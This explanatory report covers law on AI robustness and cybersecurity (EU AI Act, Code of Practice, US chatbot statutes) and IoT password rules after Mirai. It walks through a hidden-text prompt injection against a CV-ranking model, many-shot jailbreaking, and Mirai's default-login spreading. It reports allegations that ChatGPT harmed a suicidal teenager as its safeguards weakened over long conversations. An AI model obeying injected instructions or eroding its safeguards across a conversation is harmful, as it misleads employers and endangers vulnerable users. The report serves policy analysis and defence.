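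Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. For example, if a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, the images may look slightly different from those its diagnostic model was trained on, and the model's diagnoses may get worse although nobody has attacked it. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, and may use backups or fail-safe plans.

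The same paragraph requires providers of systems that keep learning after they go on sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk from feedback loops. For example, a hiring tool might learn from how well the employer's new staff perform. It gets no data on how the applicants it rejected would have done, so an early mistake about one group of people can persist.

Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. The system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The defences must suit the circumstances and the risks. For weaknesses specific to AI, they must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

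Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest the standards differ because a provider can control its own errors better than it can control attackers, who adapt. Neither standard requires perfection, because another article of the Act allows acceptable risk to remain. This allowance is consistent with Vassilev's proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

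### A hiring tool and a CV with hidden text

Suppose an employer uses a language model to rank job applicants. One applicant adds a line to their CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rank that CV first. A recruiter wouldn't see the line, but the software that extracts the text passes it to the model, which follows the instruction. This is a prompt injection, and it harms both the employer and the applicants pushed down the ranking.

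The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the Act lists AI used in employment as high-risk. Article 15(5) would most likely apply, because the hidden line is an input "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not name prompt injection, but its list of attacks is not exhaustive. The provider would have a weak argument that the employer's invitation to send a CV keeps the applicant from being an "unauthorised" third party, because that invitation does not include permission to give the tool instructions.

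The provider's duties also depend on whether the weakness is specific to AI. Nolte and colleagues propose asking whether the weakness would disappear if the AI model were replaced with software that follows rules written by people. A program that counts keywords would not follow a hidden instruction, so that weakness is specific to AI. But hidden keywords, such as a list of degrees the applicant does not have, would fool the keyword counter too. By this test, they exploit an ordinary vulnerability, which falls under the general duty in paragraph 5 but not under that paragraph's special rules for AI.

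Now suppose the applicant was not cheating and had only reused an old template that still contained someone else's qualifications in white text. The technical fault is the same, and so is the repair, which is to ignore any text that a person can't see on the page. An engineer would probably record both cases as one bug, but this one falls under paragraph 4 and its stricter wording because it is an error rather than an attack.

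The provider would have to show what it had done in technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. A checklist from a German research institute, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, suggests recording accuracy, error rates and limits, and keeping reports of tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. For hidden text, a sensible file would explain how the tool:

- prevents the attack, by reading only visible text;
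- detects it, by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page;
- responds, by sending suspicious CVs to a recruiter;
- resolves it, by ranking the affected applicants again.

Nolte and colleagues also read Article 15 as requiring the provider to assess each component of a system. Most research on robustness tests models, but the Act regulates whole systems. A provider that tested only the language model could miss the hidden text, because the fault begins in the software that extracts it.

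Even with a complete file, the provider would not know what test result is good enough. Researchers often measure robustness by how much accuracy a system loses when they alter its inputs. Suppose the provider tests 1,000 ordinary CVs and the tool is 98% accurate, making 20 mistakes: it shortlists 10 unqualified people and rejects 10 qualified ones. The provider then adds hidden instructions to the unqualified applicants' CVs, and the tool shortlists 50 of them instead of 10, which lowers its accuracy to 94%.

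The provider could truthfully report either a loss of four percentage points or five times as many unqualified people on the shortlist. Article 15 does not specify which measure to use or how large a loss is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues call for research on "robustness hacking", which they compare to companies choosing the fairness metric that makes their system look best.

### Separate duties for the most capable models

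The 2021 draft did not address general-purpose models, so legislators added rules for them during the negotiations. Article 55 imposes duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The experts who led the drafting of guidance on these duties assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be affected. They warned in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

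Under Article 55, providers must evaluate their models, including through documented adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Recital 115 covers jailbreaks by listing "circumvention of safety measures" among the threats that cybersecurity has to address. Article 15's wording about "unauthorised third parties" would fit jailbreaks less well, because the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a customer who is authorised to use it.

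Article 55 has no equivalent of the robustness requirement in Article 15(4). Nolte and colleagues conclude that the Act does not require general-purpose models to be robust to noisy or unfamiliar data, although research suggests that such data causes problems for these models too. The Act does not explain the omission, which the researchers think may be the result of complicated political negotiations.

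### Jailbreaks in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign it can comply by other means, and signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

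Under Measure 5.1 of the chapter, a company's safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which explicitly includes jailbreaks and also covers attempts to retrain the model so that it stops refusing. The company has to take into account how it releases the model. If it lets anyone download the model, for example, it can't rely on filters or account bans.

The chapter treats jailbreaks as a safety issue, while its separate cybersecurity commitment covers theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Attacks on a model's behaviour therefore fell under robustness in 2019, cybersecurity in the Act and safety in the Code. A security team that reads only the cybersecurity commitment would miss the measure on jailbreaks.

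The Code gives more detail about the evidence companies must gather than about the results they must achieve. Companies must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations, for which red-teaming is one suggested method. These must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, which could catch some of the accidental failures that Article 55 does not mention.

After release, a company must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an existing one. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

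The Code also requires a "safety margin", which is an allowance for error when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic uses the same term differently, for harmless requests that a classifier blocks. Under the Code, the company has to allow for the possibility that testers did not bring out the model's full abilities, or that attackers will get around its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or recalling the model.

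Before putting a model on the market, the company must send a report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report must compare the risks with and without safeguards, explain how the safeguards satisfy Measure 5.1 and what their limits are, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An official could judge a jailbreak much better with this material than after hearing only that it was "narrow".

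Measure 5.1 sets no maximum attack success rate and no minimum number of expert hours. A company whose safeguards took UK AISI seven hours to break could argue that the safeguards were sufficiently robust. The AI Office would have to judge that claim by what an attacker could do after breaking them.

### Safeguards against sexual deepfakes

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, is more explicit about what happens when people get around a safeguard. It bans certain AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and is not limited to high-risk systems.

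It covers systems built for this purpose. It also covers any other system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, if the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to reliably prevent it. According to the recital, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must consider foreseeable ways around the safeguards and correct misuse that it observes or others report.

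One successful jailbreak would therefore not necessarily make an image generator illegal, but a provider that ignored a widely known jailbreak would be in a weak legal position. This standard is more realistic than requiring a guardrail that nobody can bypass, as US officials reportedly did for Fable 5. The same rule would be harder to apply to hacking. A tester can usually recognise a sexual image, even if consent is harder to check, but harmful and harmless requests about code can look alike.

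### What scholars object to

The split between robustness and cybersecurity conflicts with earlier EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity to include accidental as well as deliberate threats. Yet under the AI Act, a certificate issued under that law counts as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Nolte and colleagues warn that this could confuse companies about which definition applies. The 2026 amendments contain a similar rule for systems that meet the EU's product security law.

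There is still a case for treating accidents and attacks separately, because a provider can estimate how often ordinary accidents happen by sampling real data, whereas an attacker looks for the rare input that makes the model fail. Researchers make the same distinction but call the two sides natural and adversarial robustness. Legislators could have used those terms and still written different duties for each.

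The Act leaves several other terms undefined. "Consistent" performance could mean that accuracy varies little over time, but some variation is unavoidable and the Act does not specify how much is acceptable. "Model flaws" has no established meaning in machine learning and could refer to coding errors or to weaknesses in a model that works as designed.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and Article 55 an "adequate" one. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the two words could mean the same. This is more convincing than reading "adequate" as a lower standard, which the English allows, because the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both.

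Paragraph 5 also omits the organisational measures that paragraph 4 requires. For the hiring tool, these might include a procedure for recruiters to question a surprising ranking. This omission is less serious because the employer has separate duties to follow the tool's instructions.

In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that a better general definition would not solve the problem. A provider has to know which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand, and both depend on how the system is used. They compare two systems that use the same broad kind of neural network to detect disease in medical images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue slides, and researchers tested it against six methods of deliberate attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from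 a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it still worked on American images.

A test for one of these dangers would reveal little about the other. Likewise, the hiring tool could resist every hidden instruction and still misread CVs with two columns.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine. The Wall Street Journal tried an improved version, which lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The losses came from a series of poor decisions, some of them manipulated by users, rather than from a single wrong answer. A provider could therefore report high accuracy on individual answers for an agent that still fails at its job. Gardhouse and colleagues think robustness comes closer to describing this problem than accuracy or consistency does, but is still hard to achieve in practice.

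### The missing standards

The Act leaves the technical details to European standards. The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, then decides whether to accept them. Companies don't have to follow an accepted standard, but those that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

CEN and CENELEC took on the work in May 2023, with a deadline of 30 April 2025. By November 2025 they expected to finish in early 2026, according to Tamponi and colleagues. In June 2026 the European Parliament and Council still cited the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

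When Tamponi and colleagues wrote, Europe had adopted only one international standards document on robustness, an overview of ways to assess neural networks. These include measuring a loss of performance, proving mathematically that a model withstands certain changes, and relying on experiments and expert judgement. The document describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no current model can do. It is also under copyright and not freely available. A further part, on attacks and changes in data, was still being prepared.

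The Commission's research centre wants a few standards that apply to all kinds of AI but are clear enough to guide a particular product. Tamponi and colleagues think this is hardly feasible for robustness. They propose general standards for shared principles, more detailed ones for each field, and a public collection of test methods that companies could add to between updates to the standards. A standard for hiring tools could then list hidden text as a threat and describe how to test for it. But the standards bodies, which are already behind schedule, would have to write more standards.

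### Whether open wording helps the law keep pace

The argument for vague wording is that a fixed number would soon be out of date. The Act ties the required level of robustness to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as defences improve. If legislators had capped the success rate of jailbreaks at 50% in 2024, the cap would have looked lax within a year, when Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers brought the rate far below that in the company's own tests. Broad wording can also cover attacks legislators did not name, such as the hidden line in the CV.

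General wording such as "sufficiently robust" works only if someone keeps explaining what it requires. The Code of Practice is an encouraging example. Its drafters finished it in nine months, and "sufficiently robust" did not need rewriting when UK AISI automated its search for jailbreaks in February 2026. The drafting chairs also asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

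The standards are a discouraging example, because legislators had to move the law's deadlines while waiting for them. Nolte and colleagues add that even finished standards can fall behind the technology.

Open wording therefore seems to suit Article 55 better than Article 15. A specialised office can question a handful of large developers individually about what "sufficient" means. A small company that sells hiring software can't rely on such discussions, so it needs a test it can run. As a compromise, regulators could fix the test method and leave the threshold open. To test how software handles hidden text, they could require every provider to use the same set of altered CVs and report the same measures, then set a stricter threshold as defences improve.

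### When the duties apply

Amendments to the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They delayed the start of Article 15 for hiring tools and similar systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
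| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that create sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for hiring, education, law enforcement and other listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

The Commission can now demand information about a general-purpose model, require access to it or order its recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The amendments also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Any such company that defies the office's orders can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

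The office will need specialists to judge whether a safeguard is good enough. In 2025, the Code's drafting chairs recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit and urged the Commission to recruit as actively as UK AISI does.

Nobody can enforce Article 15 before December 2027, and even then it will not cover every hiring tool on sale. If a provider has already put a particular type and model on the market by that date, it has to comply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore still be using a tool in 2029 that follows instructions in hidden text, without the provider having breached Article 15. How long such tools remain exempt will depend largely on whether regulators treat replacing the underlying language model as a significant change,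 because providers have good reason to replace it whenever a better one comes out.

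## Chatbot safeguards that weaken in long conversations

ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken simply because a conversation has gone on for a long time, whereas the EU's rules on jailbreaks concern people who try to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged this weakening on 26 August 2025, the same day that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product. OpenAI replied that their son had misused it, partly by getting around its safeguards.

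### What OpenAI acknowledged

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

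OpenAI also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. The company could adjust a classifier's threshold fairly quickly, but a model whose trained behaviour changes during a conversation is harder to fix.

The statement does not explain why the training degrades. The likely reason is that a chat model has no separate list of rules to check before each reply. It generates the reply from all the text it is given, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier answers. After several hundred messages, nearly all of that text is the conversation, and the model tends to continue in the same manner. After weeks of sympathetic, agreeable answers, another one fits the pattern better than a refusal does.

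In 2024, Anthropic's researchers deliberately produced a version of this effect by filling long prompts with invented exchanges in which an assistant answered harmful questions. The more exchanges they included, the more likely the model was to answer the next harmful question. A chatbot that a distressed person talks to every night is also responding to a long record of its own compliance, although the person isn't carrying out an attack.

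Longer conversations also give a chatbot more chances to produce a harmful reply, even if its safeguards don't weaken. Suppose 0.2% of its replies to a distressed user are harmful at any point in the conversation. Over 300 replies, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − 0.998^300, or about 45%. If the safeguards also weakened as the conversation continued, the 0.2% rate would rise and so would this chance. A tester can separate the two effects by sending the same message at the start of a conversation and again after 200 exchanges.

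### Single-turn and multi-turn tests

Many safety tests are single-turn: the tester sends one prompt, grades the answer and starts a new conversation. A multi-turn test grades the model within a longer exchange. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) contains the best-known comparison, which their lawyers took from OpenAI's report on GPT-5. According to the complaint, GPT-4o, the model the Raines' son used, scored 100% on single prompts about self-harm instructions but only 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues.

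By those figures, a model with a perfect score failed about one test in four under more realistic conditions. The drop may not be due to length alone, because the two tests could also have differed in difficulty. It is still enough to show that a perfect single-turn score is poor evidence of how a model will behave in long conversations.

OpenAI has since reported better results. According to The Decoder, the company said an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable answers in suicide-related tests from 77% to 91%, and it reported over 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations. If the 95% refers to whole conversations, up to one in twenty still goes wrong. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show that long conversations are now safer than shorter ones.

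OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described changes to help ChatGPT recognise danger that emerges gradually. Neither announcement gave rates for the same test at different conversation lengths, the figures a regulator would most need.

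### The Raines' case for a defective product

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about suicide. The *First Amended Complaint* alleges that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign and offered to help write a note. In the last weeks of his life, he sent more than 300 messages on some days.

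According to the Raines' lawyers, California law treats a product's design as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. The lawyers argue that GPT-4o is defective on both grounds, and that no consumer would expect safety features to "degrade" during normal use.

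However, the family's lawyers do not think degradation was the main problem, and call that explanation a "distraction". They point to OpenAI's written rules. Until May 2024, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests for self-harm content. Under the new version, it was supposed to give people in distress a space to feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI also moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care, although the rules still prohibited encouraging or enabling self-harm. The lawyers add that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange, which degradation over long conversations can't explain.

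The two explanations imply different fixes. If the new instructions caused the failure, OpenAI could restore the old refusal. But a model learns to refuse through training, so a restored refusal could also weaken over a long conversation. The complaint's stronger proposal is an automatic stop enforced by a separate system, like the one the lawyers say OpenAI used for copyrighted text.

They argue that OpenAI already had what it needed to intervene. Its moderation system allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50% confidence and 23 with over 90%, yet nothing ended the conversations or alerted his parents. The same system gave the last image he uploaded a self-harm score of zero, but a rule that ended conversations at 90% confidence would have taken effect well before he uploaded it.

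The complaint leaves out how many other people such a stop would cut off. Some would be in distress but no immediate danger, and a flat "I can't answer that" could leave them with nobody to talk to. OpenAI could reduce that risk by handing the conversation over to a person or a crisis line, which is close to what a group of clinicians recommended in September 2025. Setting the threshold involves the same trade-off between false positives and false negatives as for jailbreaks, except that a false positive here may also hurt someone vulnerable.

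### The company's defence

In its answer to the lawsuit on 25 November 2025, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about having suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

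Futurism quotes the most disputed passage, in which the company's lawyers attribute any harm at least partly to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* summarises OpenAI's supporting argument that Adam broke its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings. Eli Wade-Scott, one of the family's lawyers, told PolitiFact that the company was being disingenuous in shifting liability.

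OpenAI is in effect describing a jailbreak, much like the ones GAO's investigators used. But that description does not settle who is responsible. A teenager who hides suicidal thoughts is doing what many suicidal people do, and a company that trains its product to respond to suicidal users has to expect some of them to conceal what they mean.

The word "unforeseeable" is therefore important to OpenAI's defence. OpenAI's August statement weakens that claim, because the company wrote that people were using ChatGPT during acute crises and that it had "learned over time" about the weakness in long conversations. It did not say when it learned this. The Raines have to show what OpenAI knew, or should have known, before April 2025, and the August statement alone doesn't prove that.

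The 100 referrals are also relevant, but they can't show that the safeguards worked, because a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one reply and give harmful help in the next. OpenAI's count of bad responses in GAO's tests had the same weakness.

OpenAI also objects that the family quoted their son selectively. The company said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had given the court the transcripts under seal, and added in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. The full transcripts could show whether the warnings became rarer as the conversations went on, and whether Adam's explanations came before or after the harmful answers.

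### Where the lawsuit stands

On 3 February 2026 a judge coordinated the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned. Lawyers for the families who asked for coordination had argued that it would avoid inconsistent rulings in an area where appeal courts have decided very little.

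*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more cases in October 2026 and expected them to join the existing group. The Raines and OpenAI have so far put forward only allegations and defences. A court would have to decide whether a safeguard that weakens is a product defect, and how much responsibility a user bears for getting around it.

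### What federal and state officials asked for

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, acted within weeks of the lawsuit. On 11 September 2025 it sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, how they make money from users' engagement and how they enforce age limits. The companies had to describe their tests but did not have to pass any. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it collect information for a study without accusing anyone. The subpoenas it sent in 2026, by contrast, concerned possible violations.

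State attorneys general were blunter. In August 2025, 44 of them warned that they would hold AI companies responsible for harm to children. On 5 September the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing OpenAI's plans to restructure, wrote to the company about the Raine case and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. They concluded that whatever safeguards were in place had not worked. That was a fair judgement of the outcome, but they did not say whether the cause was a bad instruction, a missed classification or training that became less effective as the conversation went on.

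Dozens of attorneys general came closer to addressing the technical problem in a letter that December. They asked 13 companies to test models before release for answers that flatter users or feed their delusions, and to allow independent audits. The letter created no new legal duty.

States began suing in 2026, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix report that the October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and also point out that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. A court can judge the main accusation by comparing what the company promised with what the product did, without deciding how robust a chatbot ought to be.

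### What the new statutes require

California's SB 243 is the best-known law on the subject. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, before Adam Raine died, so the case did not prompt it, though it probably made the bill easier to pass.

It applies to "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. A bot that a business uses only for customer service is exempt. A general chatbot with a memory could well be covered, because the definition turns on what the system can do. Operators have these main duties:

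| Duty | Who it protects | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | All users | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services |
| Disclosure | Anyone who could reasonably take the bot for a person | State clearly that it is not human |
| Reminders | Users the operator knows are minors | Suggest a break at least every three hours, and repeat that the bot is not human |
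| Sexual content | Users the operator knows are minors | Take reasonable measures to prevent it |
| Reports | The public | From July 2027, report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on protocols and the number of crisis referrals |

None of these duties requires a robustness test. The law requires operators to have a protocol, but does not specify how often it must work, or whether it must work as well on the three-hundredth message as on the first. The law does require "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation, but this applies to what users express, not how reliably the model responds.

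The yearly report could mislead because it counts referrals to crisis services. A chatbot that often refers people to a hotline and then gives harmful answers would have a high count, as would one that works well. OpenAI says ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals to crisis resources and trusted people in the Raine case.

The three-hour reminder is the only duty that depends on conversation length. Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, according to the *First Amended Complaint*, so he might have seen one reminder on a typical day, or none if he spread his use over several sessions. A reminder may persuade someone to stop, but if they continue, the model is still responding to the same long conversation. The duty also depends on the operator knowing the user's age. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16, and a court might have to decide whether that counts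 as knowing his age.

Courts could still interpret the law more strictly. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A plaintiff could argue that a protocol that predictably fails in long conversations isn't a protocol "for preventing" harmful content. An operator would answer that the law requires it to maintain a protocol, not to guarantee the result.

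New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, requires a protocol with "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation. This law also contains no measure of how well the protocol works, though "reasonable efforts" gives a court more room to examine that. It extends the three-hour reminders to adults, and the state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks it.

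California's legislators also passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the bots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, among other dangers. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that AB 1064 could amount to a total ban for minors. The bill probably would have had that effect, because no developer can show that a current model is incapable of giving a harmful answer.

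A state could adopt a rule between the two bills by requiring operators to run the same simulated conversations at several lengths, such as 1, 50 and 300 messages, and publish how often the model gives a harmful answer at each. Clinicians would have to help write the conversations and grade the replies, and the state would need to keep some of the conversations secret so that developers couldn't train for the test. OpenAI's work on simulating extended conversations suggests that large companies could already do this, though small operators might need the state to supply the test.

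## Product security rules after the Mirai botnet and the Jeep hack

California's 2025 chatbot law requires a protocol for suicidal users but doesn't require a test of whether it works. The state's 2018 rule for makers of internet-connected devices is much easier to check, because an inspector can buy two cameras of the same model and see whether they come with the same password. In 2016, the Mirai malware had used shared factory passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of devices. Some years after two researchers took control of a Jeep, car makers became subject to a different kind of rule, under which officials audit how a company manages security.

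### How Mirai spread

Many device models left the factory with the same login on every unit. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) uses the malware's leaked source code to explain how Mirai exploited these shared logins. An infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for other devices that accepted logins through Telnet, an old remote-login system. It tried 10 logins on each one it found, picked at random from a list of 62. The passwords on the list included "123456" for one make of camera and "1111" for a Xerox printer. If a login worked, the infected device reported it to a server. A separate program then logged in and installed the malware, and the newly infected device began searching too.

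Suppose a camera's login was on the list and Mirai was equally likely to pick any of the 62. A visit of ten guesses would succeed about 16% of the time (10/62), and at least one of 20 visits would succeed about 97% of the time. If the factory had given each camera its own password of eight random lower-case letters, there would have been about 209 billion possible passwords, and ten guesses would almost never have worked.

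Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices that were searching for victims at the start of each hour. They had seen Mirai traffic from 55.4 million internet addresses, but they did not count addresses because one device can use many. The UK government uses the figure of 300,000, while the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Support for SB-327 Information Privacy* (2017) cites an estimate of more than 2.5 million by April 2017. The higher estimate may be a running total, which would be larger than the number infected at any one time.

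The botnet briefly reached 600,000 devices in late November 2016, after someone added an attack on a software flaw in home routers, so default passwords alone don't account for that peak. Bursztein, a co-author of the paper, attributes all 600,000 to default logins in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, although he describes the router attack later in the same post.

Mirai first made headlines in September 2016, when it flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with traffic. Far more people noticed on 21 October, when an attack on Dyn disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Twitter and other sites. Dyn ran part of the system that browsers use to find websites. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attackers were probably targeting gaming services such as PlayStation's and disrupted the other sites by accident. About 71% of the attacking IP addresses in Dyn's sample matched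 known Mirai devices, so other machines may also have taken part.

### California's password clause

Senator Hannah-Beth Jackson introduced SB 327 in February 2017, four months after the Dyn outage. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2017), as amended that May, was mostly about privacy, although the timing suggests a direct response to the outage. Devices would have had to signal when they were recording and get consent before collecting more data than they needed. The bill also required "reasonable" security features, but it did not mention passwords. According to Keller and Heckman's *California Enacts First IoT Cybersecurity Law*, it was known as the "Teddy Bear and Toaster Act".

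One of its supporters, the Center for Democracy & Technology, cited Mirai, ransomware that locked hotel guests out of their rooms, a talking doll that broke children's privacy law, and a vibrator that collected data about its users.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1906* (2018), a companion to SB 327, included the password wording by May 2018. Legislators had dropped the rules on recording and consent by the time the governor signed SB 327 that September. The law took effect on 1 January 2020.

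The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018) still requires a device to have security features that are reasonable for what it does. If people can log in from outside the local network, it counts as reasonable to give each unit a unique password or to make the owner set a new login before first use. A company that ships a shared password has not automatically broken the law, but it would have to show that its security was reasonable anyway. The password clause gave companies a specific way to comply. They had criticised the Federal Trade Commission's "reasonable security" standard as too open-ended, according to Law360's *Calif. Starts Ball Rolling With Novel Internet of Things Law* (2018).

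### From a British code to a European law

British officials drew on Mirai more openly. The minister's foreword to the UK Government's *Secure by Design*, a review from March 2018, names it together with WannaCry, the attack that Moussouris used as an example in the export control talks. According to the review, companies had not fixed the problem themselves because a camera's maker paid none of the immediate cost when an attacker used the camera to flood someone else's website, and because buyers could not easily tell a secure camera from an insecure one. The government proposed a voluntary code of 13 steps and threatened to make it compulsory if companies did not act quickly.

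According to *Policy background*, the UK Government's explanation of the later law, only 9% of manufacturers had an adequate programme for receiving reports of vulnerabilities in 2018, and only 13% did a year later. Parliament passed that law, the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022*, in December 2022.

Meanwhile the government had worked with ETSI, a European standards body, on an international standard based on the same principles, EN 303 645, which ETSI adopted in June 2020. The standard requires every password on a device that is out of its factory state to be unique to that device or chosen by the user, according to StrictDoc's *ETSI EN 303 645 v2.1.1*. ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security* lists "no default passwords" first among its top three recommendations.

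The UK Government's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* (2023) made this a legal duty from 29 April 2024, seven and a half years after the Dyn outage. They also ban sequential passwords, such as "password1" and "password2", and passwords that anyone could work out from a serial number. Manufacturers must publish a contact for security reports and the minimum period for which they will supply security updates. The Record called the UK the first country to ban guessable default passwords on such devices. Australia's 2025 standards closely follow the British ones, according to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2025).

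The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is much broader. It covers products whose foreseeable use includes a connection to a device or network (European Parliament, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2024). The Parliament approved it by 517 votes to 12 in March 2024. It entered into force that December (cyberresilienceact.eu, *The Cyber Resilience Act*) and applies from 11 December 2027 (Wikipedia, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Its main requirements are that products have a level of security that suits their risks, no known exploitable vulnerabilities and, where applicable, secure default settings (Danish Standards, *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025). A camera with a shared password would probably fail, but the Act also covers flaws that nobody had thought of when legislators wrote it.

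Mirai explains the password rules in the British and Californian laws better than it explains why the laws were passed. Security specialists already knew that default passwords were a weakness. An earlier botnet, Carna, had used default logins to reach 420,000 devices, more than Mirai usually controlled. *A Code of Practice for Security in Consumer IoT Products and Services*, a blog post by the person who drafted the British code, describes earlier work on security standards for mobile phones. The Dyn outage gave officials an example that anyone could understand, but Britain legislated only after its voluntary code had made little difference.

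### The Jeep and Regulation 155

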